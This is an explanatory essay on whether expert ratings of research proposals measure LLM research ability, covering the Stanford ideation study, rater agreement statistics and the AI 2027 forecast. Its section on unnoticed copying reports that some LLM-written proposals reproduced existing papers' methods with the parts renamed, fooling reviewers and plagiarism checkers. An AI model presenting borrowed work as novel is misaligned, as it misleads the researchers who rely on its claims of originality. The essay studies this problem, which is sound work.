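# Are Expert Ratings of Research Ideas a Sound Measure of AI Research Ability?

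## What is an expert idea rating, and what is it used to show?

An expert idea rating is a score that a researcher gives to a proposed study before anyone has carried it out. For decades, grant agencies have had panels score proposals and have funded the ones near the top. More recently, AI researchers have used expert ratings to test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs can write research proposals in bulk, but it is hard to know whether the proposals are any good. So researchers ask scientists in the field to score them, usually without saying who or what wrote each one.

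An idea here is a written proposal, often a page or two long, that sets out a problem, a method and experiments to test the method.

### How a rating study works

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran one of the larger studies of this kind at Stanford University. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, they compared proposals from human researchers with proposals from an LLM-based program they had built. Their procedure shows how many decisions go into such a study.

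Si and colleagues limited the ideas to natural language processing research on prompting, which studies how best to word and structure the instructions people give to an LLM. Such projects need little hardware, which mattered because the team planned from the start to have people carry out some of the ideas. They took seven topics from conference calls for papers: bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. Each human writer picked one, and the program wrote a proposal on the same topic. Otherwise, an LLM might have chosen safer topics than people do, and the reviewers' scores would have reflected the choice of topic.

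Every proposal followed the same template, with a title, a problem statement, a motivation, a proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, examples of test cases and a fallback plan. The 49 human writers each had ten days and spent five and a half hours on average.

Writing style can reveal whether a person or an AI wrote a proposal, even when the authors' names are hidden. Si and colleagues therefore told an LLM to rewrite all the proposals in a single style and format without changing their content, and the first author checked by hand that the human proposals had lost nothing. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, the same as chance.

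The 79 reviewers, mostly PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, each reviewed two to seven proposals on topics they had chosen. Each reviewer got at least one proposal from a person and one from the program, but never their own or one from their own institution. Two to four people reviewed each proposal. They spent about 32 minutes on each review and gave scores from 1 to 10, with written reasons, on four criteria. Novelty is how much the idea differs from existing work, feasibility is whether someone could carry out the steps, excitement is how much the finished project would matter to the field, and expected effectiveness is a forecast of how well the method would work.

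Reviewers also gave an overall score, and they did not weigh the four criteria equally. The overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement, 0.73 with novelty, and 0.10 with feasibility, where 1 means that two scores always rise and fall together and 0 means that they are unrelated. A high overall score therefore mostly meant that the reviewer found the idea exciting, and was little indication of whether anyone could carry it out.

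Scores out of ten are hard to compare across raters, because one may give a 6 to a proposal that another would give a 4. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking raters to choose between two proposals. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed computer scientists two unlabelled proposals on the same task and asked them to pick the better one on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. The raters could also declare a tie or call both proposals bad.

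### Why researchers rate ideas when they could try them

Chen and colleagues point out that a research idea has no reference answer, whereas a programmer can check generated code by running it and a translator can compare a machine translation with a reference text. The closest substitute is to do the study and see the results.

Testing ideas by carrying them out is expensive. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out some of the earlier proposals. Each had three months, and they spent 103 hours on average, about as long as two hundred of the 32-minute reviews. They were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, or about $2,700 per idea before computing costs, compared with $25 for a review. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, even though Si and colleagues had deliberately kept the ideas small enough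 for three months' work. In fields where a project takes years, ratings may be the only measure available.

A rating is thus a proxy, a quantity that researchers can measure in place of one that is harder to get at.

### Reliability and predictive validity

The usefulness of a proxy like this depends on its reliability and its predictive validity, which people often confuse. Suppose a cinema chain asks its staff to score trailers so that it can book films audiences will enjoy. Reliability is how closely repeated scores of the same trailer agree, whether they come from two employees or from one employee a month apart. Predictive validity is how well the scores forecast how much audiences like the film.

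The staff could agree almost perfectly and still be useless as forecasters. Everyone might respond to the same stirring music and quick cutting, which the studio can add to a trailer for any film at all. A little algebra makes the point exact. Write a score as

$$x = t + b + e$$

where $t$ is the part that depends on how good the film is, $b$ is whatever else about the trailer moves every viewer alike, and $e$ is the whim of one viewer on one day. If the three parts vary independently, the correlation between two viewers' scores is

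$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(t) + \mathrm{var}(b)}{\mathrm{var}(t) + \mathrm{var}(b) + \mathrm{var}(e)}$$

because $t$ and $b$ are common to both viewers and $e$ is not. Only $t$ helps to forecast the film. Let $b$ make up 80% of the variation and $e$ the remaining 20%, with nothing left for $t$: the viewers' scores correlate at 0.8, which most people would call good agreement, and they forecast nothing. The reverse cannot happen, since scores that are all whim cannot forecast anything either. So reliability is necessary, and it is the easier of the two to demonstrate, because it takes only more raters. Predictive validity takes an outcome.

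*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, measures how well experts agree about research proposals in AI safety, the field that works on preventing harm from AI systems. Ten researchers scored 135 LLM-written proposals from 1 to 5, and the study turned the scores into preferences between pairs of proposals. At first, those preferences matched other researchers' preferences 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The match rose to 68% after raters discussed their disagreements in pairs and the study kept only the judgments they had marked as strongly confident. The comparison was with researchers outside the discussion pair, so the gain did not come only from partners persuading each other. But nobody carried out any of the proposals, so the data cannot show whether the filtered preferences pick out better research. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that expert preference is a proxy, and they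 chose safety research partly because it so often lacks a ground truth.

In 2024, Si and colleagues raised the same worry about using LLMs as judges, which might be more consistent than people but rely on spurious cues. The follow-up is the only large test of predictive validity so far. In most cases, the scores ideas received beforehand correlated only weakly with the scores of the finished projects.

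### Three uses, three burdens of proof

Researchers use expert ratings of ideas to show at least three things, and evidence that is good enough for one can be much too weak for another.

The most modest use is to rank AI systems against each other, which is what Chen and colleagues did. They collected over 6,000 votes from 105 computer scientists on proposals from 14 LLMs and five research agents, programs that wrap an LLM in a longer routine of drafting and revision. To get from votes to a league table they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of inferring strength from wins and losses. Each system $i$ has a strength $s_i$, and the model takes the chance that $i$ beats $j$ to be

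$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two equally strong systems each have a one-half chance of winning a comparison, and the stronger system's chance rises towards 1 as the gap widens. Chen and colleagues found the strengths that made the actual votes most probable, counting ties as half a win each, and converted them to Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. An agent called AI-Researcher, running on the model DeepSeek V3.2, scored 1276.5, and the same model without the agent scored 1099.5. On the usual Elo scale, this 177-point gap means the agent should win about 73% of their comparisons, again counting ties as half a win.

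Using expert ratings to rank AI systems against each other is fairly undemanding. The systems all need the same starting material, so Chen and colleagues gave each one the titles and abstracts of the papers that an existing paper cites, and allowed no searching. The ranking should also hold up with different judges, and it barely changed when they recalculated it from random halves of the panel. But the ranking doesn't show how good the systems are in absolute terms. The formula uses only differences in strength, and the main ranking counts a verdict of "both bad" as a draw, so uniformly weak systems could produce much the same table as brilliant ones. The table also includes no human proposals for comparison. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a leaderboard of "proposal-stage expert preferences", which is about right.

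Developers can also tune a system to ratings. The 2024 Stanford study did this to a mild degree. Its program generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, too many for anyone to read, so Si and colleagues needed an automatic way to find the best. They collected 1,200 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, with their review scores and decisions. They rewrote the submissions as proposals and asked several LLMs to pick the accepted one from a pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%, so they used Claude to compare ideas in a tournament. They settled on five rounds because the ten ICLR papers ranked highest after five had much better review scores than the ten ranked lowest (6.42 against 4.69). They chose both the model and the number of rounds based on how well the results agreed with human reviewers. Other researchers now go further by training a model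 to predict human ratings, then using its predictions as the reward when they train a second model to produce ideas.

This use requires far more of a rating than ranking does. Even if someone has checked that a score tracks quality among ordinary proposals, tuning selects for the highest-scoring proposals, where any shared bias, the $b$ in the trailer example, will be concentrated. The Stanford case has a further problem because the conference reviewers had read whole papers with results, while the program was judging plans.

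The most ambitious use of expert idea ratings is to claim that AI ideas match or beat human ones. That claim needs a fair human baseline, meaning ideas from capable people working under defensible conditions. A claim that they match also needs an equivalence test, which checks whether two groups differ by less than a margin stated in advance, since a small study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. The usual example is the 2024 Stanford study, whose reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, that the study compares two particular processes, in which the program drew on thousands of attempts and each person contributed one idea.

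Zhang and colleagues also sort claims about automated research into five levels of strength. A fourth-level claim ties a result to the judgments of a defined group of people, or to outcomes for them. A fifth-level claim is about a contribution to science, which they treat as a direction for future evaluations. Blind reviews by 79 researchers are evidence for a fourth-level claim, but people often draw conclusions from such reviews that are closer to the fifth level.

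### How a rating result reached a forecast

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In the January 2027 entry, a system called Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at research engineering, which means designing and running experiments. It also matches a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist in "research taste", which *AI 2027* describes as deciding what to study next, choosing experiments and having early ideas about new paradigms.

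Taste matters in these forecasts because computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, so a system that picks the right ones gets more out of the same machines. *TastyBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls taste a "compute efficiency multiplier" for that reason, and divides it into choosing what to pursue and choosing how to pursue it.

In a note to its sentence about Agent-2, *AI 2027* cites the Stanford study and a paper on an AI co-scientist as "some evidence that AI systems already have some basic research taste".

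In *AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports, Part 3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davies argues that the study does not support the scenario. He points out that nobody had carried out the ideas, and that Si and colleagues warned that ideas which sound novel and exciting might not become successful projects. The program could not reliably pick out its own best ideas, and only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct. People had also chosen the topics, which Davies thinks is "perhaps half the difficulty".

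Davies treats the citation as support for the claim about "designing and implementing experiments", but the note follows the phrase about taste and is only about taste. He never quotes the note, which is much more cautious than the sentence it is attached to. The scenario is also less optimistic about taste than his post suggests. Two months later in the story, OpenBrain still needs its human engineers because taste has proved difficult to train.

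His other objections are stronger, since taste is largely the ability to choose, and the program was worst at choosing. When Si and colleagues tested their ranker on the study's own ideas, it matched the reviewers' division into strong and weak 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time, which limited how well any ranker could match them. When the first author picked 49 of the best AI ideas by hand, 32 were ones the ranker had not chosen. However, the ranker distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones well above chance, and reviewers found even the ideas it selected more novel than the human proposals.

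The Stanford study seems enough to support the note's claim of "some evidence" of "some basic" taste. That support was weaker by June 2025, when the follow-up came out and the AI ideas lost their lead once people had carried them out. The study never supported the 25th percentile figure, because it did not measure where an AI system would rank among the scientists of a leading company, and *AI 2027* does not say that it did. The figure is *AI 2027*'s own forecast, but the note marker comes directly after it, so a reader who does not follow the link could easily take the study as its source.

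## Have experts rated AI ideas above human ideas?

In the 2024 Stanford study, reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ideas, slightly less feasible, and about equal in overall quality. How much we can conclude from this result depends on where the human ideas came from and whether reviewers can recognise an old idea in new words.

### What the Stanford reviewers scored

The reviewers scored three sets of 49 proposals, one written by humans and two generated by the program. The program's automatic ranker picked the best ideas for one AI set, and the first author, Chenglei Si, picked the other by hand from everything the program had produced. The two AI sets overlap, so they are not independent samples. All three sets have the same mix of topics, from 11 proposals on factuality down to four each on bias and mathematics.

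These are the average scores out of ten, with the reviews of each proposal averaged first:

| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas, picked by the program | AI ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The study's 298 reviews were not independent, because each proposal had several reviews and most reviewers wrote three or four. A lenient reviewer could therefore raise several scores. Si and colleagues tested the difference between AI and human ideas in three ways. They compared all the reviews as if they were independent, then compared the average scores for each proposal, and finally calculated how much higher each reviewer had scored AI ideas than human ones. The last test cancels out leniency because it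 compares each reviewer's scores only with that reviewer's other scores. They also made every test stricter to account for the number of criteria, since running more tests makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance.

The program's own picks led in novelty by 0.80 points in the first test, 0.76 in the second and 0.94 in the third, and each lead was statistically significant. The lead was 0.76 in a regression that allowed for differences between topics, reviewers and ideas together. Their lead in excitement was significant in two of the three tests, and their small lead in overall score was not significant in any. The hand-picked set had a significant lead in overall score in two tests and fell just short of significance in the other.

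On the review form, a novelty score of 5 meant that an idea differed somewhat from existing work but not enough to make a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough. The AI ideas averaged a little under 6 and the human ideas a little under 5. An overall score of 5 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold of a major AI conference. The human ideas and the program's own picks both averaged below 5, so the study mostly compared ideas that its reviewers would have rejected.

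The AI ideas scored 0.14 points higher for overall quality, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 points in favour of the human ideas to 0.64 in favour of the AI ideas. This does not show that the two are equally good. An equivalence test with a margin of half a point would narrowly fail, because the AI ideas could be better by slightly more than that. It is still useful to know that the AI ideas are unlikely to be worse by as much as half a point.

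The reviewers' written comments fit the scores. They described human ideas as closer to existing research and to the field's usual problems and datasets, and often as incremental. One wrote of a human proposal, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work." Reviewers complained that AI proposals were vague about key steps, chose datasets that did not suit the question, left out obvious comparisons or made unlikely assumptions. One AI proposal involved further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, although Si and colleagues had told the program to keep its ideas feasible.

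### Where the human ideas came from

The 49 writers were competent but mostly junior researchers, with an average of 12 published papers each. Thirty-six were PhD students and nine were master's students. Si and colleagues paid them $300 per idea and promised another $1,000 to the writers of the five best ideas.

Afterwards, 37 of the 49 writers said that they had come up with their idea on the spot, and the other 12 had already had it in mind. On average, the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas. Si and colleagues concluded that they had probably collected median-level ideas. Writers with an excellent idea also had a reason to keep it to themselves, because other people were due to carry out some of the proposals. All of this would favour the AI in the comparison.

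The 43% figure is less damning than it looks, however, because writers compared the idea with past ideas that they "actually worked on", and people work on only a fraction of the ideas they have. An idea that ranks near the middle of that group is better than most of its author's passing thoughts. The figure is also the writers' own estimate, which could be too high or too low.

Selection favoured the AI more clearly. The program had about 200 distinct ideas to choose from on each topic, and four to 11 of them reached the reviewers. Each human writer submitted one idea, after whatever selection they did in their head. The program's ranker was weak, so its tournament may have helped little. Si's own selection helped more, since the hand-picked ideas scored about half a point higher overall than the program's picks.

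That half point is hard to attribute to the AI, because one of the researchers, Si, chose the ideas. Si and colleagues disclosed that before the study he had expected the AI ideas to be rated higher, while his two co-authors had expected no difference. The reviews were blind, so his expectation could have affected the result only through his choice of ideas.

The proposals also differed in length, and the effect of this is harder to predict. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. An LLM rewrote every proposal in the same style, but this could not have closed the gap because the LLM was instructed to keep every detail. Extra detail can look like careful planning, and Si and colleagues mention extra examples and implementation details as ways a writer might signal quality. But a longer plan also gives reviewers more to criticise, and they still called the AI proposals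 vague. The regression had terms for topic, reviewer and idea but none for length, so it cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of who wrote the proposal.

A few of the study's choices helped the human writers. They rated their familiarity with their chosen topics at 3.7 out of 5 and had far more time than they used. Si and colleagues also removed one of the writers' 50 ideas because it was essentially a paraphrase of an existing paper's abstract. The writers had promised not to use AI tools, so the baseline is people working without AI, though many of them may now use it.

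These differences matter more for judging whether an LLM has as good a sense of what to study as a researcher does than for deciding whether to use the program. The program threw away thousands of drafts, which doesn't matter to a user because drafts are easy to generate. It does matter when comparing the program with the researchers, who had no such pile to choose from.

### What happens when nobody notices a copy

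Novelty is the only criterion on which the program's own picks beat the human ideas in every test. It is also where reviewers are easiest to fool, because a reviewer who has never seen an idea before cannot tell whether it is new. The Stanford form encouraged reviewers to search for related work, and in 80 of the 298 reviews they linked to existing papers to explain why a proposal was not novel. But half an hour leaves little time for searching, and nobody had asked them to look for copying.

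Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked experts to look for it. They recruited 13 experts and told them to presume that each document borrowed from earlier work and to find the source. The sample was 50 documents written by LLMs:

- 36 new proposals on 12 topics, which Gupta and Pruthi generated with the Stanford program
- four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples
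- ten papers that the developers of The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers, had published as examples

For the new proposals, each expert saw five on a topic they knew well and chose three to check.

The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works. Whenever a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score according to their replies. After this check, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had a 4 or 5, and seven of those had a 5. Including claims whose source authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. Five of the 12 were published examples. The other seven were new proposals, or 19% of the 36 new proposals.

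One of the copies was a Stanford proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a method for estimating how confident an LLM should be in its answers. Gupta and Pruthi matched it step by step to the method in a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, with the parts renamed. For example, the proposal used the name "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how similar each answer is to every other answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun agreed with the match. In the Stanford study, the proposal received an average overall score of 6, marginally above the acceptance threshold, while the human proposal that Si and colleagues showed beside it received 5.5.

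To screen out unoriginal proposals, the program searched Semantic Scholar for similar papers and asked an LLM to compare each proposal with the ten closest. It rejected about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested this method on 480 proposals that GPT-4o had written, on their instructions, as disguised copies of known papers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the method caught 51.3% of them. When they gave Claude the source paper, it caught 88.8%, so most of the failures came from not finding the source. They also gave 36 copies each to OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and neither caught any.

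It is possible to estimate how much this could matter to the Stanford result. Suppose that a share $c$ of a group's ideas are copies that nobody noticed, and that these scored the same as the rest of the group, with an average of $m$. If the reviewers would have given them a score of $r$ had they known, the corrected average is

$$m' = m - c\,(m - r)$$

The AI ideas had an average novelty score of 5.62. On the Stanford form, a 1 meant that many existing ideas were the same and a 3 meant that very similar ones were easy to find, so 2 is a reasonable score for a copy. An unnoticed copy that gets the average score is therefore rated 3.62 points too high. The AI lead of 0.76 points would vanish if $c$, the share of AI ideas that are unnoticed copies, were 0.76 / 3.62, or 21%. That is close to the rates that Gupta and Pruthi found, so unnoticed copying could explain the whole lead.

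It could also explain much less. Some reviewers had presumably already recognised a source and marked the idea down, in which case the formula subtracts those points twice. Looser borrowing might deserve a score of 3, which would raise the break-even share to 29%. The human ideas need the same correction, but its size is unknown because Gupta and Pruthi checked no human proposals. If one human idea in ten was also an unnoticed repeat, the break-even share would again be 29%. A student proposing an idea on the spot could easily reinvent a paper they have not read, so the human rate is unlikely to be zero.

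Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling experts to presume plagiarism may have led them to see too much of it. In four cases, the supposed source's authors disagreed with the expert and lowered the score by at least two points. Nobody asked source authors about documents that the experts had scored 3 or below, so the check could not find plagiarism that the experts had underrated. The experts also had limited time and may have missed sources, so Gupta and Pruthi think their figure is probably a lower bound.

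The word "plagiarism" is also open to dispute. Most research combines earlier methods, and a score of 4 is an offence only because the document gave no credit. But the Stanford template had no section for related work or references, so a proposal that followed it had no obvious place to give credit. When Gupta and Pruthi asked LLMs for citations, the LLMs mostly named a few well-known papers. Whatever the right word is, a method that matches an existing paper step by step is not novel, and it is the lack of novelty that affects the scores.

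More reviewers would help only if one of them happened to know the source. In the trailer example, good disguise of the source would count toward $b$, the part of the score that affects every viewer in the same way.

### Scientists rating AI ideas about their own papers

One way to find reviewers who know the literature is to ask researchers about their own work. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, using 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They had an LLM extract the research puzzle, background and hypotheses from each preprint. They then gave 26 LLMs the puzzle and background, without the hypotheses, and asked for new hypotheses.

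Their example is the puzzle of why poor borrowers repay small loans more reliably when the lender makes a whole group responsible for each member's debt. The human hypothesis is that members watch each other and pressure anyone who falls behind. An LLM would get only the puzzle and some facts about this kind of lending.

Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists to rate AI hypotheses. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 supplied usable ratings, giving 25,139 sets of scores. Each participating author rated five hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how likely they would be to study each one. Average scores were in the middle of the scale in every field. A middle score for novelty meant that the hypothesis introduced some new ideas, but ones to be expected from the background.

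This is much more data than the Stanford study had, but it cannot show whether AI ideas beat human ones, because the scientists did not rate any human ideas. They also knew the hypotheses came from AI, and the survey warned them that some might be deliberately weak. Before they rated anything, the survey showed them the hypotheses from their own paper and asked whether they were summarized accurately. If the scientists compared the AI ideas with anything, it was probably an idea they had already chosen, worked on and written up, which is a very hard human baseline to beat.

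Bao and colleagues found that scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They measured resemblance with a text similarity score, on which identical texts score 1. A hypothesis that was 0.1 closer to the scientist's own scored about 0.3 points higher on probability and 0.2 higher on feasibility, but 0.3 lower on novelty. The scientist was also more willing to study it, even after controlling for those three scores. More senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI ideas, although they rated the ideas' quality about the same as junior scientists did.

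Novelty mattered less here than at Stanford. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to study it was 0.31 points higher, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The two groups were in different fields and answered different questions. The Stanford reviewers judged other people's proposals by conference standards, while the scientists here were deciding whether they would do the work themselves. Even so, a system whose main advantage is novelty may look better to a reviewer than to someone who would have to spend a year on the idea.

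In an earlier evaluation, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, rated how interesting they found 4,451 AI-generated ideas. Each idea was for a project between the person rating it and another group leader. Such ratings can help show which ways of generating ideas work better, or in which fields. But like those in the larger survey, they do not show how a colleague's suggestions would have scored, because the group leaders rated only AI ideas.

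### Published papers as the human baseline

Ideas that people think of for a study are the weakest human baseline, and ideas that became published papers are a much stronger one. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, used 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they had an LLM summarise the central idea and identify four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They then gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine LLMs and asked each for a new idea.

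Chen, Zhao and Cohan studied what kinds of ideas people and LLMs have, rather than which are better. They had an LLM sort every idea into seven categories of motivation, such as a contradiction in the evidence or a missing explanation, and seven of method, such as building a tool or deriving a result mathematically. On a set of 150 papers, the LLM's sorting agreed well with that of two of the authors.

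The LLM ideas were far more likely than the human ideas to connect existing research. A gap between separate lines of research motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the LLM ideas, depending on the model. The method was to combine or unify existing approaches in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the LLM ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan summarised the spread of ideas with normalised entropy, which is 1 when ideas are divided evenly among the categories and 0 when they all fall into one. For motivations, the human ideas scored 0.93, and the LLMs ranged from 0.55 to 0.76.

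This repetition would be very hard to see in a rating study. The same LLM judge that sorted the ideas also scored how precisely each one identified the problem to be solved, from 0 to 3. Ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and the human ideas 2.56, so individually the AI ideas look as precise as published work. The Stanford reviewers read about four proposals each, so if the AI ideas were repetitive, few reviewers would have seen enough of them to notice. A proposal to connect two previously unconnected areas can deserve a good novelty score, but a hundred such proposals are less impressive than their average score suggests.

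Some of the gap may come from the task. Chen, Zhao and Cohan worked backwards from a finished idea to the papers behind it, then asked LLMs to find gaps across those papers. Giving someone half a dozen related papers and asking for an idea encourages them to combine the papers. The original researchers started from a much messier mix of reading, failed experiments and conversations, and they could rewrite their motivation once they knew the results. It seems unlikely that this explains a fourfold difference in motivations, but nobody gave human researchers the same short reading list, so we can't tell.

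AI ideas also score lower than published papers on a rough measure of importance. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares AI ideas with later human papers that cite the same starting papers. It estimates how influential an AI idea might be from the citations of similar papers, adjusted for year and field. The AI ideas averaged 0.387 and the human papers 0.492, and the human papers were ahead in 11 of 12 fields. The estimate is weak, since the method's predictions for human papers had a correlation of only 0.155 with the citations those papers received.

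Published papers are an unfairly strong baseline, whereas ideas written for a fee are an unfairly weak one. Before a paper is published, researchers have dropped most of their ideas, changed the others when experiments failed, and gotten past reviewers. Si and colleagues still thought the tougher comparison was worthwhile. In July 2024, they generated and stored AI ideas on 23 topics from EMNLP, a language-processing conference, before it had announced that year's accepted papers. They registered a plan to compare the two sets once the papers came out.

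The Stanford data allow a rough estimate of how much a stronger human baseline could change the result. If a writer's ideas follow a bell curve, the edge of their top 10% is 1.1 standard deviations above the edge of their top 43%. The novelty scores of the human proposals had a standard deviation of 1.26, but that includes disagreement among reviewers and differences between writers, so suppose the standard deviation for one writer's own ideas is half that. Asking for a top-10% idea would then add about 0.7 points, nearly all of the AI's 0.76-point lead in novelty. On overall quality, the same assumption would put the human ideas about half a point ahead. The one-half figure is a guess, and the writers were not ranking their ideas by novelty in particular. The calculation also strengthens only the human side.

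Stronger selection of the AI ideas matters about as much, since hand-picking them raised their overall score by half a point. The original gap was only 0.14, so the side with the better selection scores higher overall. The Stanford reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than these particular human ideas, but the study doesn't show that AI has more novel ideas than researchers do. Showing that would take human ideas that their authors had reason to think were good, and a search for copying in both sets.

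## How noisy are the ratings, and what can averaging repair?

Each proposal in the 2024 Stanford study had two to four reviewers, who often disagreed. Averaging several scores cancels out some of the disagreement. How much averaging a study needs depends on whether the goal is to pick out one good idea or to compare two groups of ideas.

### How often reviewers agree

*Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the novelty scores that reviewers gave 98 of the Stanford proposals. Two reviewers of the same proposal gave it the same score out of ten 19.6% of the time, and were within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. On average, their scores differed by 1.80 points.

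Reviewers would sometimes agree even if they had read different proposals, so those figures need a baseline. The novelty scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If scores follow a bell curve with that spread, two reviewers scoring unrelated proposals would match exactly about 15% of the time, come within a point 44% of the time and differ by about 2.05 points on average. The Stanford reviewers, scoring the same proposal, agreed only a little more than that.

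Krippendorff's alpha is a statistic with this comparison built in. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between people who rated the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were dealt out to items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Liu and colleagues got 0.258 when they measured disagreement by the squared gap between scores, and 0.236 with a version that uses only the order of the scores. So the squared gaps between reviewers of one proposal were about 74% as large as they would be by chance. An alpha of this kind is close to the correlation between two viewers' scores in the trailer example, which is the reliability of a single rating.

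Si and colleagues avoided alpha because few of their reviewers had rated the same proposals, which left little data for calculating it. Instead, they randomly split each proposal's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of all the proposals. They then checked how well the other half's scores agreed with that division, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.12 between the two halves' scores.

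For comparison, Si and colleagues give agreement rates of 66.0% for a reviewer consistency experiment at NeurIPS 2021, an AI conference, and 71.9% for 1,200 submissions to ICLR 2024. They think agreement was lower on their proposals mainly because reviewers had no experimental results to look at. Conference papers also tend to have more reviewers than these proposals did, which makes each half of the reviewers larger and its average less noisy. Some of the difference may therefore come from the number of reviewers rather than from how hard ideas are to judge.

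The correlation of 0.12 may be lower than the alpha of about 0.25 partly because reviewers agreed less about overall quality than about novelty. The published standard deviations allow a rough check. Individual overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.90 for the human ideas and 1.70 for the AI ideas. If reviewers agreed no more than chance, the proposals' average scores would still have a standard deviation of about 1.2 in either group. The actual figures were 1.16 for the human ideas and 1.34 for the AI ideas, so the overall scores show no sign of agreement on the human ideas and modest agreement on the AI ideas. Combining the two groups gives a single-reviewer reliability of roughly 0.1. That estimate is shaky, with only 49 proposals in each group, but it is consistent with the 56.1%.

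### Two figures that don't fit together

*Ideation Arena*, which ranked AI systems by computer scientists' votes, reports agreement in two ways that give very different impressions. The project compared 24 systems, counting two versions of each research agent. For each comparison, Chen and colleagues picked two systems at random, showed their proposals in random order and chose a rater who had listed the topic as an area of expertise. Raters judged novelty from the supplied papers and their own knowledge, without looking anything up. For overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather spend time and resources on.

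More than one person judged some of the comparisons. On overall quality, two raters agreed 56.8% of the time, counting a tie as half a vote for each side, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. The alpha looks like fairly good agreement, even though 56.8% looks close to guessing.

Some of the contrast comes from the scales, since chance is 0 for alpha and about 50% for agreement. But putting the two on the same scale makes the conflict clearer. Chen and colleagues calculate that raters voting at random, with the panel's usual share of ties, would agree 50.57% of the time. The raters therefore covered only a small part of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

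$$\frac{56.8 - 50.57}{100 - 50.57} \approx 0.13$$

An alpha of 0.61 on this scale would require the raters to agree about 81% of the time. Treating ties differently can't account for a gap that large, because raters called only about one comparison in ten a tie. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have calculated alpha from averaged results, such as how often each system won, but that is a guess.

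The 56.8% figure is safer because it has a stated baseline and is close to what Chen and colleagues found in small trials in biology (53.9%) and physics (55.6%). Agreement on the other criteria was weaker. On feasibility it was 53.8%, against 51.68% for random voting. Corrected for chance, that is an agreement of 0.04, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

Chen and colleagues describe their agreement as comparable to the Stanford study's, and 56.8% does look much like 56.1%. The Stanford test was easier, however, because it used only the best and worst ideas and compared groups of reviewers where there were enough of them. The Arena figure is for two individuals and an ordinary pair of proposals. For bell-shaped preferences, two people whose strength of preference has a correlation of $r$ will agree on the better of two options with probability

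$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

An agreement rate of 56.8% corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.2. That is close to the alpha for the Stanford novelty scores, even though the two studies used different raters, proposals and scoring methods.

### How much more raters help

In the trailer example, a score was the sum of quality ($t$), shared bias ($b$) and one person's whim on one day ($e$). The whim depends partly on the day, so the same scientist may score the same idea differently some weeks later.

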